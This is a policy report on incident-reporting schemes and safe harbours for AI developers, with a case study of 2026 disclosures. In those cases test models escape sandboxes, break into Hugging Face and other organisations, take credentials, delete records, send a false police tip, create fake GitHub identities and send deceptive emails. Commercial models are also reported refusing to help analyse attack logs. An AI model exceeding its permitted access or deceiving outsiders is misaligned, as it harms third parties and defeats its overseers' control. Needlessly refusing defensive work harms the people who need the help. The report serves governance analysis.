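# Voluntary membership in AI safety standards bodies and legal protection for companies that disclose incidents

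## Membership, incident reports and the kinds of legal protection

A voluntary standards body writes shared rules or practices for its members or for an industry, and no company has to join it. Some are old and formal, like the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes a management standard for organisations that build or use AI. Others are alliances, forums and consortia that AI companies have set up to agree on how to test and secure models and what to tell one another when something goes wrong. The leading developers (the companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) have joined some of these bodies but not others.

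Membership is a small commitment when it involves only fees and staff time on drafting committees, but a larger one when members must share information about their own failures. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, has drafted the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that the scheme would require participating companies to disclose certain mishaps and preserve detailed records of them. These records can help other companies avoid the same failures, but a regulator can also treat them as admissions, and a plaintiff's lawyer can use them as evidence in court.

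### How a voluntary rule comes to bind

A standard has no legal force of its own. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) groups ISO's AI standard with certification programmes and statements of principle as "soft law", which nobody can enforce directly.

Members of a voluntary standards body can sign an agreement to follow its rules, and a company that breaks the agreement can lose its seat or, if the terms allow, owe damages. Even without a signed agreement, critics can hold a company to a rule it has publicly accepted, though this pressure is weak wherever outsiders cannot see what the company does. Customers can be stricter than either, since a large buyer that refuses to deal with uncertified suppliers makes the voluntary standard a condition of sale.

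Insurers can do the same through the premiums they charge. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which argues for a larger insurance role in AI, gives the example of American anaesthetists. Their malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, and in response their professional society and the insurers began pooling confidential claims data and using it to draw up best practices. Doctors who adopted the practices paid premiums 15 to 25% lower. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, though medicine changed in other ways over those years, so the practices cannot explain the whole decline.

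Legislators can also make a standard compulsory for everyone a law covers by citing it in that law, a technique known as incorporation by reference. The European Union uses a softer method. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) explains that the European Commission asks the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write standards that support particular legal provisions. Once the EU has formally recognised such a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. A company may instead prove compliance some other way, at its own expense.

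### Incidents and near misses

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, or entered, changed or exposed something without authority. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. For example, it is an incident if an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself in other software) finds a password in a file and uses it to wipe a customer's database. It would be a near miss if the password had expired and nothing happened.

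Definitions of "incident" vary, and official ones tend to be narrower. Wei and Heim (2026) count near misses as incidents in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the definitions used by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the EU's AI Act require harm to have already happened. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires harm for some types of incident but not others. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls can count before anyone is harmed, if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe. New York has since adopted California's definition.

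A scheme that leaves out near misses loses most of the incidents it could collect. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. They also find a consensus in the literature that people who report their own near misses should not be punished. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* concludes instead that near misses should mostly be shared voluntarily, because a broad legal duty to report might discourage early warnings. The Forum is an industry body whose members would bear that duty, so its preference is unsurprising, but the concern about discouraging warnings is real.

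### What "safe harbour" can mean

A safe harbour is a legal rule that spares a company some liability or penalty if it meets stated conditions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of the leading developers, describes a typical arrangement in which a company that discovers a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it can receive a reduced penalty or immunity, except in certain serious or bad-faith cases. In debates about incident reporting, the term covers several kinds of protection against different parties.

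| Protection | What it does | Whom it stops | Who can still act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity | Bars penalties or lawsuits over the reported event | The regulator, prosecutor or plaintiff the law names | Anyone the law leaves out |
| Evidentiary privilege | Keeps the report from serving as evidence | Plaintiffs, prosecutors and regulators who want to demand or use the report | Anyone who can prove the same facts from logs, emails or witnesses |
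| Confidentiality | Obliges the recipient not to publish the report or pass it on | Journalists and competitors | A court that orders the report's release; a regulator that learns of the event elsewhere |
| Exemption from public-records requests | Lets a government agency refuse people who ask for the report under freedom-of-information law | Journalists, competitors and lawyers who file requests | The agency that holds the report; a plaintiff with a court order |
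| Antitrust exemption | Lets competitors share information or agree on rules without breaking competition law | Competition authorities; competitors and customers who sue under competition law | Anyone with a claim over the incident itself |
| Presumption of compliance | Treats a company that followed a recognised standard as having met the matching legal duty, until someone shows otherwise | The regulator, which must first rebut the presumption | In most cases, an injured plaintiff |

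Each of these protections can exist without the others. A company that has only a promise of confidentiality can still be fined and sued. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes roughly this arrangement, in which reports are confidential and SAFE respects existing legal and regulatory obligations. A private body could hardly offer much more, because its members can waive claims against one another by contract but cannot waive an outsider's right to sue or an agency's power to fine.

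Secrecy also sometimes benefits the public. *When it comes to AI incidents*, an essay on the OECD's AI site, separates accidents from attacks and notes that a weakness few attackers know about is best kept secret until engineers have fixed it. This is a reason to delay disclosure, but not to spare the company a penalty afterwards.

Existing incident reporting systems differ in the legal protection they give reporters. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues compared 11 systems, most of them American government schemes. Four protect at least some reporters from civil lawsuits: the aviation scheme ASRS and three that collect reports on drugs, vaccines or medical devices. Three offer no formal protection, including the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Protection can also depend on who reports. In the US drug-reporting system, it covers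 doctors and other providers who report voluntarily, but the comparison lists no such protection for manufacturers, which are legally required to report.

Most of the evidence that protection encourages reports likewise concerns individuals. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were safe from legal discovery, the process by which one side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents. Physicians' stated intentions are limited evidence of what an AI company's lawyers would decide. Wei and Heim list both discovery and antitrust among the matters that policymakers should clarify for AI.

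### Protection for outside researchers

Much of the writing on safe harbours in AI is about outside researchers who test a company's model without a contract and fear a lawsuit or a closed account, rather than about companies that disclose incidents. Their findings are usually flaws. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows a violation of a safety or security policy, whether or not harm has followed.

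*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) asked developers for a legal commitment not to sue over good-faith research and a technical commitment not to close the accounts of people doing it. It also objected to companies deciding for themselves what counts as good faith. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, also proposed a coordination centre to route each report to every company whose systems share the flaw. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other companies, published a standard text. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action against researchers, to relax some terms of service and to support them if a third party brings a claim. The promise covers only systems that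 the company owns or controls.

These promises are comparatively easy to make because the company giving the protection is also the party most likely to sue. A company that reports its own incident fears regulators, customers and strangers, and it cannot make binding promises on their behalf. A developer may have an excellent policy for protecting researchers and still have strong reasons to keep quiet about its own failures. However, researchers who can speak without fear make a hidden failure more likely to come out, and that likelihood is central to the company's decision whether to disclose it.

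### When disclosure pays

Suppose a company knows of an incident that nobody outside has noticed. Let D be the cost of disclosing it, in fines, lawsuits and lost business, and B the benefit, such as goodwill or help with a fix. Let q be the chance that the incident emerges anyway, and M the extra cost of having hidden it. A company that discloses pays D − B for certain. A company that hides the incident pays D + M with probability q and otherwise nothing. It gains by disclosing when

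D − B < q(D + M).

With the invented values D = 50, B = 5 and M = 30, disclosure costs 45 and exposure after concealment costs 80. The company should therefore disclose only if q, the probability of exposure, is above 45/80, or about 0.56. If q is 0.5, concealment is still cheaper, with an expected cost of 40.

A legal protection worth 30 that only disclosers receive lowers the cost of disclosure to 15. Exposure still costs 80, so the threshold drops to 0.19. The restriction to disclosers lowers the threshold considerably. If a company caught hiding an incident could claim the same protection, exposure would cost it 50 and the threshold would be 0.30.

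The effect of protection also depends on whether it stops the regulator or private litigants. If the invented D of 50 consists of 10 for fines, 30 for private lawsuits and 10 for lost business, a shield against lawsuits is the protection worth 30, which lowers the threshold to 0.19. Immunity from the regulator alone is worth 10 and lowers it only to 0.44. Heavier penalties for concealment could replace protection altogether, but M would have to rise from 30 to 190 to reach 0.19.

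The economics behind this comes from *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1991). In its model, a party that has done harm reports it only if the certain sanction for reporting is no greater than the expected sanction for staying silent. The authority should therefore set the sanction for reporting equal to the expected sanction for silence, or slightly below it. Parties then report the harm they have done, the authority saves the expense of finding them, and nobody has a materially stronger reason to cause harm than before.

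Their result supports modest safe harbours but not generous ones. At q = 0.5 in the invented case, a company loses 40 on average if it hides an incident and 45 if it discloses it, so a protection worth slightly more than 5 would be enough to make disclosure the better choice. A protection worth 30 would also lead the company to disclose, but it would cut the company's expected loss from an incident from 40 to 15, which weakens its incentive to prevent one. But nobody drafting a law knows q, which will differ from one company and one incident to the next. Kaplow and Shavell also assume that one authority sets every sanction, whereas courts, customers and the press decide much of what an AI company would lose.

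The inequality also assumes the company knows what happened. Firms that expect litigation may deliberately keep fewer records, as Wei and Heim note, and a company that never investigates has nothing to disclose. B counts only the company's own benefit, while most of the value of a report may go to competitors who avoid the same mistake. The inequality also omits the scrutiny that a disclosure can draw, which raises q for the next incident.

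Most importantly, the calculation starts after the company has joined. A voluntary scheme may suffer from adverse selection, attracting members with more to hide or less to lose than those who stay out. Legal protection does not guarantee that companies will join. American railways have a confidential near-miss reporting scheme modelled on ASRS, but according to Wei and Heim, only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part.

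### Learning and accountability

How much protection a scheme should give depends on what the reports are for. Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine safety-critical American industries and described the systems along seven dimensions:

- the policy goal, which is either safety learning or accountability for harm;
- who submits reports and who receives them;
- the type of incident: safety, security or rights;
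- how far the risk has developed, from a hazard through a near miss to actual harm;
- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory;
- whether the reporter is identified, confidential or anonymous;
- what the recipient does afterwards, which may be sharing, publication, an audit or regulatory action.

The goal of a reporting scheme determines most of its other design choices. A scheme for learning needs many reports, including trivial ones, and candour about causes. It tends to be voluntary and to protect reporters from punishment, often by sending the reports to an agency that cannot punish them. A scheme for accountability needs reports of serious cases that name those involved and go to someone who can act on them. Wei and Heim say systems that serve both goals are rare in practice because the goals often call for opposite designs. A company will probably not volunteer a report that goes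 straight to the agency that can fine it.

Wei and Heim also cite research that supports accountability. In American states that require companies to report data breaches to the attorney general, complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% on average. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption keys. In states that closed this gap, complaints about breaches fell by 13%. Companies evidently read exemptions closely, and anyone drafting a safe harbour should expect them to read it just as closely.

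European aviation is a partial exception. Regulation 376/2014 combines mandatory and voluntary reporting, requires the removal of identifying details, and adopts "just culture", under which people are not punished for honest mistakes. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) takes this as proof that a duty to report is compatible with not punishing the reporter, and suggests a similar approach for the reporting duties in the EU's AI Act. The analogy is imperfect because just culture mainly protects pilots, controllers and mechanics, whereas under the AI Act the company reports, and it may also be at fault.

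Gailmard and colleagues propose a legal duty to report a narrow set of severe events and a voluntary channel for the rest, with safe harbours for companies that report promptly and have not been wilfully negligent. Reports that fall under both are the hard cases. For example, a company may report what it thinks is a near miss and learn a week later that a customer lost data. The Frontier Model Forum warns that if taking part in a sharing scheme can trigger a reporting duty, companies will limit what they share. But if taking part cannot trigger that duty, a company could send an awkward incident through the voluntary channel first and claim protection for it.

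## The 2026 disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers

Between July and October 2026, several developers publicly disclosed that their models had broken into or misused other people's computer systems. Most of the incidents happened while the companies or their partners were testing the models. No safe harbour limited how regulators or plaintiffs could use the admissions, so the episode is a rough test of what happens when leading developers disclose without legal protection.

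### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, reported first. On 16 July, it announced in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its production infrastructure over a weekend. The company had detected the intrusion through its own monitoring and found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials. It had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know whose model was behind it.

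On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had escaped a sealed test environment during a test of hacking ability. They had gone to Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. OpenAI had left off the safeguards it puts on its public products because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them.

OpenAI's later technical report dates most of the events. The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service, and OpenAI told Hugging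 Face that day. Hugging Face learned who was responsible nine days after the compromise began, and the public learned a day later. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, puts the delay in telling Hugging Face at roughly ten days.

In its July announcement, OpenAI credited its own security team with discovering the activity. That is fair for the alert on 19 July, but the technical report lists earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the same kind of test, and the on-call staff advised that it did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal software service. They took the service offline, but testing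 resumed on 7 July and agents were on the internet again the next day. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. It also says its incident response leaders did not understand the significance of the agents' messages at the time.

Outsiders discovered this incident first, and their findings might soon have led to OpenAI anyway. When OpenAI and Hugging Face compared notes on 20 July, Hugging Face had already come across the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. By then q, the chance that the truth would emerge without OpenAI's help, was probably close to 1, so OpenAI stood to lose less by disclosing than by staying silent, even without a safe harbour.

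OpenAI kept adding to its disclosure. On 28 July it wrote that its models had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and that it was notifying the services' owners.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

Anthropic began reviewing its own tests on 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's announcement two days earlier. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which covered 141,006 test runs. By 24 July, Anthropic had found three incidents in which Claude models entered the systems of real organisations. All three involved tests built by Irregular, an outside company. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open.

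Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. It managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything, although the earliest incidents dated from April. In the most serious case, the model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic disclosed the incidents before anyone outside the company discovered them, and it is quite possible that no one outside ever would have.

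The case also shows that a disclosure can help other companies. Anthropic had these incidents in its logs for months but looked for them only after a competitor described a similar failure. An exchange such as SAFE is meant to help its members learn from each other in this way, but here Anthropic learned from a public announcement. It then urged other developers to run the same check.

On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident that had occurred in January and that the July search had missed. Staff had found the transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation that was preparing to investigate. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

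Anthropic also withdrew part of its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, saying the models had mistaken real targets for part of the exercise. By September it had concluded that the models had explained away good evidence that the targets were real, and that their behaviour was reckless. It also reported in September that in one case the model had deleted records, which it had not mentioned in its July account. Anthropic says its early analysis was weak because it wanted to disclose quickly.

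Early disclosure therefore carries its own legal risk. A company that publishes within a week of finding an incident will sometimes get it wrong, and a plaintiff can later compare the first account with the corrected one and ask why the first was milder. A privilege covering preliminary reports would address this risk directly. Immunity would also address it, but would shield companies from far more liability.

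### Outside testers, Meta and Google

On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models, reported 19 unauthorised actions in its own tests. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) attributes 17 of them to Anthropic's Mythos and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. The models set up false identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The Institute worked with GitHub to clean up and notify affected users. These cases differed from those in July because the Institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out.

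On the same day, OpenAI disclosed another break-in, which Irregular had uncovered. An OpenAI model with accidental internet access had attacked a real website that had the same name as the fictional company in the test. Anthropic had described an almost identical incident five days earlier.

A developer has less choice about disclosure once an outsider holds the logs. A contractor may have signed a confidentiality agreement, but it still knows what happened, and a government institute can publish its own findings. Outside testing thus raises q for the incidents it covers, whether or not the law offers the developer anything in return.

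CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had done the same to three companies. Meta and Google both confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems. By then, such an admission no longer set a developer apart from its rivals, which presumably made it easier to make.

### The October report and the Philadelphia tip

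The later disclosures concerned smaller matters. In September, OpenAI released six reports of what it called unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites, ran commands on a server it should not have touched, or bypassed limits on its access. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal. It had briefed the White House and notified each agency, and it did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

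One of the cases still became public in detail. On 18 July, Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police, who learned of it when Anthropic told them on 7 October, the date given in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the event, by far the longest delay among the incidents with exact dates.

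The table sets out the delays for the incidents whose dates are known at least to the month.

| Incident | Who detected it | When the affected party learned who was responsible | When the public learned | Did disclosure come before outside discovery? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face; OpenAI later traced it to its own models | 20 July, 9 days after it began | 21 July, 10 days after it began | No |
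| Three break-ins by Claude models, the earliest in April | Anthropic, after OpenAI's announcement | 27 July for two of the three organisations, about 3 months or more after the earliest | 30 July | Yes, for the two organisations it reached |
| Fourth break-in by a Claude model, January | Anthropic, while gathering records for METR | By 9 September | 9 September, 7 to 8 months later | Apparently |
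| False tip to Philadelphia police, 18 July | Anthropic | 7 October, 81 days later | 9 October, 83 days later | Yes |

Most of the delay in Anthropic's summer cases came before anyone had discovered the break-ins. Anthropic notified the affected organisations within three days of finding the three break-ins and published within six. Legal reporting deadlines commonly run from discovery, and under such a deadline Anthropic would have counted as prompt even though one victim had been unaware of its break-in since spring. A deadline of this kind would also give companies no reason to search old logs.

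### Legal and commercial consequences

The companies' disclosures and the press coverage of these incidents mention no lawsuits, fines or formal investigations of a named developer, and no customers who left because of what a developer had admitted. This includes the incidents involving Hugging Face, the organisations that Anthropic's models entered, and the Philadelphia police.

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement when the culprit was still unknown, but no charge or other result is known. GitHub confirmed that the models in the British tests had broken its terms of service. *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), by the Indian news agency IANS, reports that Anthropic's October disclosure prompted a White House directive for AI firms to secure their systems. This is the nearest thing to a regulatory response, though it rests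 on a single account. The directive it describes applies to the whole industry, so it did not single Anthropic out for disclosing.

It is less clear what a developer had to disclose. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, observed that the Hugging Face incident had raised questions about what disclosure the law requires when an AI system causes unintended harm. American state laws and the EU's code of practice set deadlines for reporting certain serious incidents to authorities, but these deadlines do not cover notifying victims.

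Hugging Face had good reasons not to sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent, and OpenAI's announcement included his thanks for the collaboration. OpenAI also admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives defenders access to its models for security work. This access had some value because the commercial models Hugging Face tried during the emergency had refused to analyse the attack logs, and its engineers had used an open-weight Chinese model instead. The two companies could also expect to do business again. A hospital or a small retailer in the same position would have had less to gain from staying on good terms with OpenAI.

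The absence of lawsuits is also weak evidence because little time has passed. Plaintiffs usually have at least a year or two to sue, and only five months passed between the first disclosure and early December. The known damage was mostly modest, which makes a claim hard to value. Anthropic also did not name the organisations, so the people whose records were in the affected database may not know they have grounds for complaint unless the organisation told them. Naming victims would probably bring more claims, which gives a company without legal protection another reason to leave the names out, in addition to the legitimate reasons Anthropic gives.

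OpenAI, at least, prepared for legal trouble. In its technical report, it mentions outside counsel and experts "retained to assist counsel", including the security company CrowdStrike. American companies often hire investigators through their lawyers after a breach so that they can claim privilege over the findings. OpenAI does not give this as its reason, and it published a long account anyway. The arrangement may still let it keep the investigators' working papers out of court.

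Both companies nonetheless published statements that would be useful to a plaintiff's lawyer. OpenAI conceded that it might have acted on earlier signals. Anthropic wrote that several precautions by it and its partner, including closer checks on internet access and live monitoring, could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Negligence cases are often about whether the defendant could reasonably have done more. Both companies made these admissions without a safe harbour, which is the best evidence in the episode against the view that developers will say nothing useful without one.

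The most visible burdens were ones the companies imposed on themselves. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July. OpenAI accepted slower research in exchange for tighter controls, and on 25 July it halted all training and use of the research model that had done most of the damage. These burdens can't be attributed wholly to disclosure, because a responsible company would have had to fix the same faults even without disclosing them.

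### Praise and blame

OpenAI's disclosure was poorly received, even though it came within two days of the decisive alert. Three days after the announcement, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported growing calls for a fuller account. The following week, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) compared the 23-page report from Hugging Face, the victim, with OpenAI's short update. Jake Williams, a security specialist quoted by Tom's Hardware, called the escape a control failure because a properly contained model could not have done what these models did. The critics wanted more disclosure as well as better security, so a fuller first statement might have spared OpenAI some of the criticism.

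Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing, then listed how its own incidents differed. It wrote that it had found them through a proactive review, and that its models had gone through an open connection, whereas OpenAI's had exploited an unknown flaw. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asked whether the announcement was a real worry or marketing, and one of the firm's analysts, Chirag Mehta, parodied it as a boast about having hacked more companies than OpenAI. When a product's power is part of its appeal, admitting that it is dangerous can also advertise it, and outsiders will discount the admission accordingly.

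The Philadelphia police complained that Anthropic took months to tell them that one of its AI models had submitted a false tip (Landymore, 2026, *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*). In a statement quoted by Fortune, the department spoke of "real victims, grieving families" and said that technology companies must keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. A spam filter had caught the tip and it did almost no practical harm, but the department's reaction was angrier than anything Hugging Face said publicly about the break-in at its own company.

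### Whether early disclosure paid

OpenAI disclosed its incident ten days after the event, the fastest of the cases in the table, but drew the most sustained criticism. It was also the only case in which the disclosure came after outside discovery, because Hugging Face had already made the attack public. Anthropic took months longer to disclose its break-ins but did so before the victims did, and its reception was milder on the whole. The comparison may suggest that critics care more about whether a company comes forward before someone else finds out than about how many days it takes.

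Even that is doubtful, because the incidents differ in other ways. OpenAI's was the most serious, and much of the damage fell on a well-known company that published its own account. Anthropic's came to light second, after the shock had faded and when people could compare it with OpenAI's worse one. The Philadelphia case involved a long delay and an affected party that had no commercial tie to the developer and a strong public reason to object. There are only four or five cases and at least as many explanations, so nobody can isolate the effect of timing.

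Anthropic's July decision is the most informative of them because concealment was a real option. Two of its victims had noticed nothing, and telling them made them potential plaintiffs. The value of q appeared to be below the 0.56 threshold of the original example, but the other quantities had probably changed. If a rival's worse incident cut the cost of disclosure, D, from 50 to 20, and the favourable comparison raised the benefit, B, from 5 to 10, then with M still at 30 the threshold would fall to 10/50, or 0.20. Irregular also knew about the incidents, and journalists were by then asking every developer about its tests, so q may well have exceeded 0.20. The public record is also consistent with Anthropic's managers simply having thought that the victims ought to know.

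If this calculation is roughly right, the conditions that favoured disclosure in July were temporary. The next company with an unnoticed incident in its logs may have no competitor's announcement to prompt a search, and no worse incident to be compared with if it discloses. The comparisons here also leave out any developer that found such an incident in 2026 and kept it secret, so they cannot show how companies that stayed silent fared.

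## The Open Secure AI Alliance and its draft incident exchange

In July 2026 each developer decided for itself whether to disclose an incident, whom to tell and how much to say. SAFE, a draft incident exchange, is meant to replace those separate decisions with a standing agreement. Its drafters belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance, which the chipmaker Nvidia launched on 27 July, six days after OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Hugging Face is a member, but OpenAI and Anthropic are not.

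### Launch and purpose

The alliance grew out of a campaign for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. On Friday 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies signed a public letter supporting these models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Nvidia announced the alliance the following Monday. Its launch post, *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, called on policymakers to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities" and warned that blanket restrictions would concentrate power in a few closed providers.

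Nvidia's main example was the Hugging Face intrusion. When commercial models refused to help, Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM 5.2 to examine more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. The Next Web's *A Chinese model saved Hugging Face* notes that Z.ai, the Chinese company that built the model, is not in the alliance. The Trump administration was considering restrictions on Chinese open models at the time, so the launch was also lobbying. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by The Next Web, thought the launch did not address Washington's concern, because officials there were worried about Chinese theft of American technology rather than about openness.

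Members also contribute software. Nvidia released a framework that makes an AI agent's behaviour easier to test and audit, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise works on a system that lets a network verify an agent's identity. At its launch, the alliance focused on vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker can exploit. Neither Nvidia's post nor the announcement from the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, proposed a scheme for reporting incidents; that proposal came eight days later.

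### Who joined

The best figure for the number of founders is 37. The launch-day announcement, the Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026), lists 37 partners, including Nvidia and the foundation itself, and The Next Web also counted 37. Other early reports gave different numbers. Axios named two companies and added "more than 25" others. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*, counted nearly 40, and Chen (2026), in *Nvidia leads new Open Secure AI Alliance to build shared cybersecurity defenses*, counted more than 40.

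SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reported that membership had passed 120 by 4 August. By October, Nvidia's launch post listed 122 organisations, each as an "inaugural partner", so the list no longer shows who founded the alliance. The total also overstates the number of independent members, since it includes, for example, both GitHub and its owner Microsoft, and both Red Hat and its owner IBM.

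Nvidia assembled the alliance, and the Linux Foundation now hosts it as a project. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat wrote the first draft of SAFE with other members. Most of the listed organisations sell security products, cloud services, business software or hardware. Several build AI models, including Microsoft, Thinking Machines Lab and SpaceXAI (the maker of Grok), which all joined at launch.

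OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were not members at first. Amazon joined later, as did the model developers Mistral and Cohere, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were still absent in October. Google's closest connection is Wiz, a security company that it agreed to buy in 2025 and that was on the October list. A subsidiary's membership would not oblige Google's AI researchers to report anything.

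### What members would report

The Linux Foundation published the SAFE draft on 4 August as a request for comments, which means that anyone can propose changes and no company is yet bound by it. The drafters want AI developers, companies that deploy models, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure to take part. Axios lists three types of incident that members would agree to report:

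- an AI system accesses or exploits someone else's system without authorisation;
- an AI system breaches confidential information;
- an AI system keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised.

Members would also report certain near misses. The draft makes the motives of the model and its operator irrelevant: "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." A model's belief that its target was a simulation may explain an event, but the company must still report it. The drafters almost certainly had Anthropic's July disclosure in mind, since Anthropic had said five days earlier that its models mistook real companies for part of an exercise. Anthropic later withdrew much of that explanation. SAFE would have required the first report whichever account was correct, so companies would have one less reason to delay reporting while they work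 out what their models believed.

The definition clearly covers the break-ins of 2026, but it fits some other cases badly. When Claude sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, it used a public form. It entered no private system and exposed no confidential information, so Anthropic might not have had to report the incident that took longest to reach its victim. The fake GitHub accounts that models set up in the British tests are also borderline, because they broke GitHub's terms of service but GitHub lets anyone open an account. A definition that included deceiving third parties would cover both cases.

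### Evidence and deadlines

After an incident, a member would have to preserve a detailed record of it. TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines* counts nine categories of evidence in the draft, including prompts, tool calls, execution traces, the agent's identity and permissions, and the points where a human approved an action. In an interview with Axios, Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, compared this record to an aircraft's flight recorder. In his analogy, the recorder is the harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions, because the harness has access to everything the agent does.

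TinyFish, which sells AI web agents, adds that a list of required evidence determines which incidents investigators can recognise. If a company never logged an agent's permissions, for example, nobody can later show that the agent exceeded them. The concern is practical, since Anthropic could not have found its break-ins without old transcripts.

The draft sets five deadlines, which Axios and Cybersecurity Dive describe.

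| Deadline | What the member must do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify the organisations affected |
| 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible data exposure |
| Four business days | Send SAFE an initial confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Provide an update on the repairs |

The 30-day report is the weakest of these duties, because publication is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", and nearly every company that fears a lawsuit can point to a legal constraint. The duty to notify victims is stronger and probably more useful, since a victim can't change its passwords or check its systems for damage until it knows about the break-in.

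If the deadlines run from discovery, they would have changed little in July, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was slow once it understood what it had found.

The rule on near misses might have made more difference, because a report on OpenAI's earlier warning signs could have alerted other developers before the break-in at Hugging Face. But a company that misjudges a near miss, as OpenAI's staff did, will not report it, even if it has promised to report near misses.

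### From a report to shared guidance

SAFE would analyse the reports it received to find failures that recur across companies. The Linux Foundation says the reviews would extend beyond the model to its safeguards, tools, runtime environment, monitoring, human operators and suppliers. In 2026, Anthropic's models reached the internet because of a misunderstanding with a contractor, which a review of the models alone would have missed.

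The results could include reusable tests, rules for detecting attacks, standard configurations and guidance on responding to incidents. Companies could then check whether a recommended safeguard works on their own systems, which would be the main benefit of the exchange. For example, if a test for accidental internet connections had been distributed in early 2026, several developers might have avoided the same mistake.

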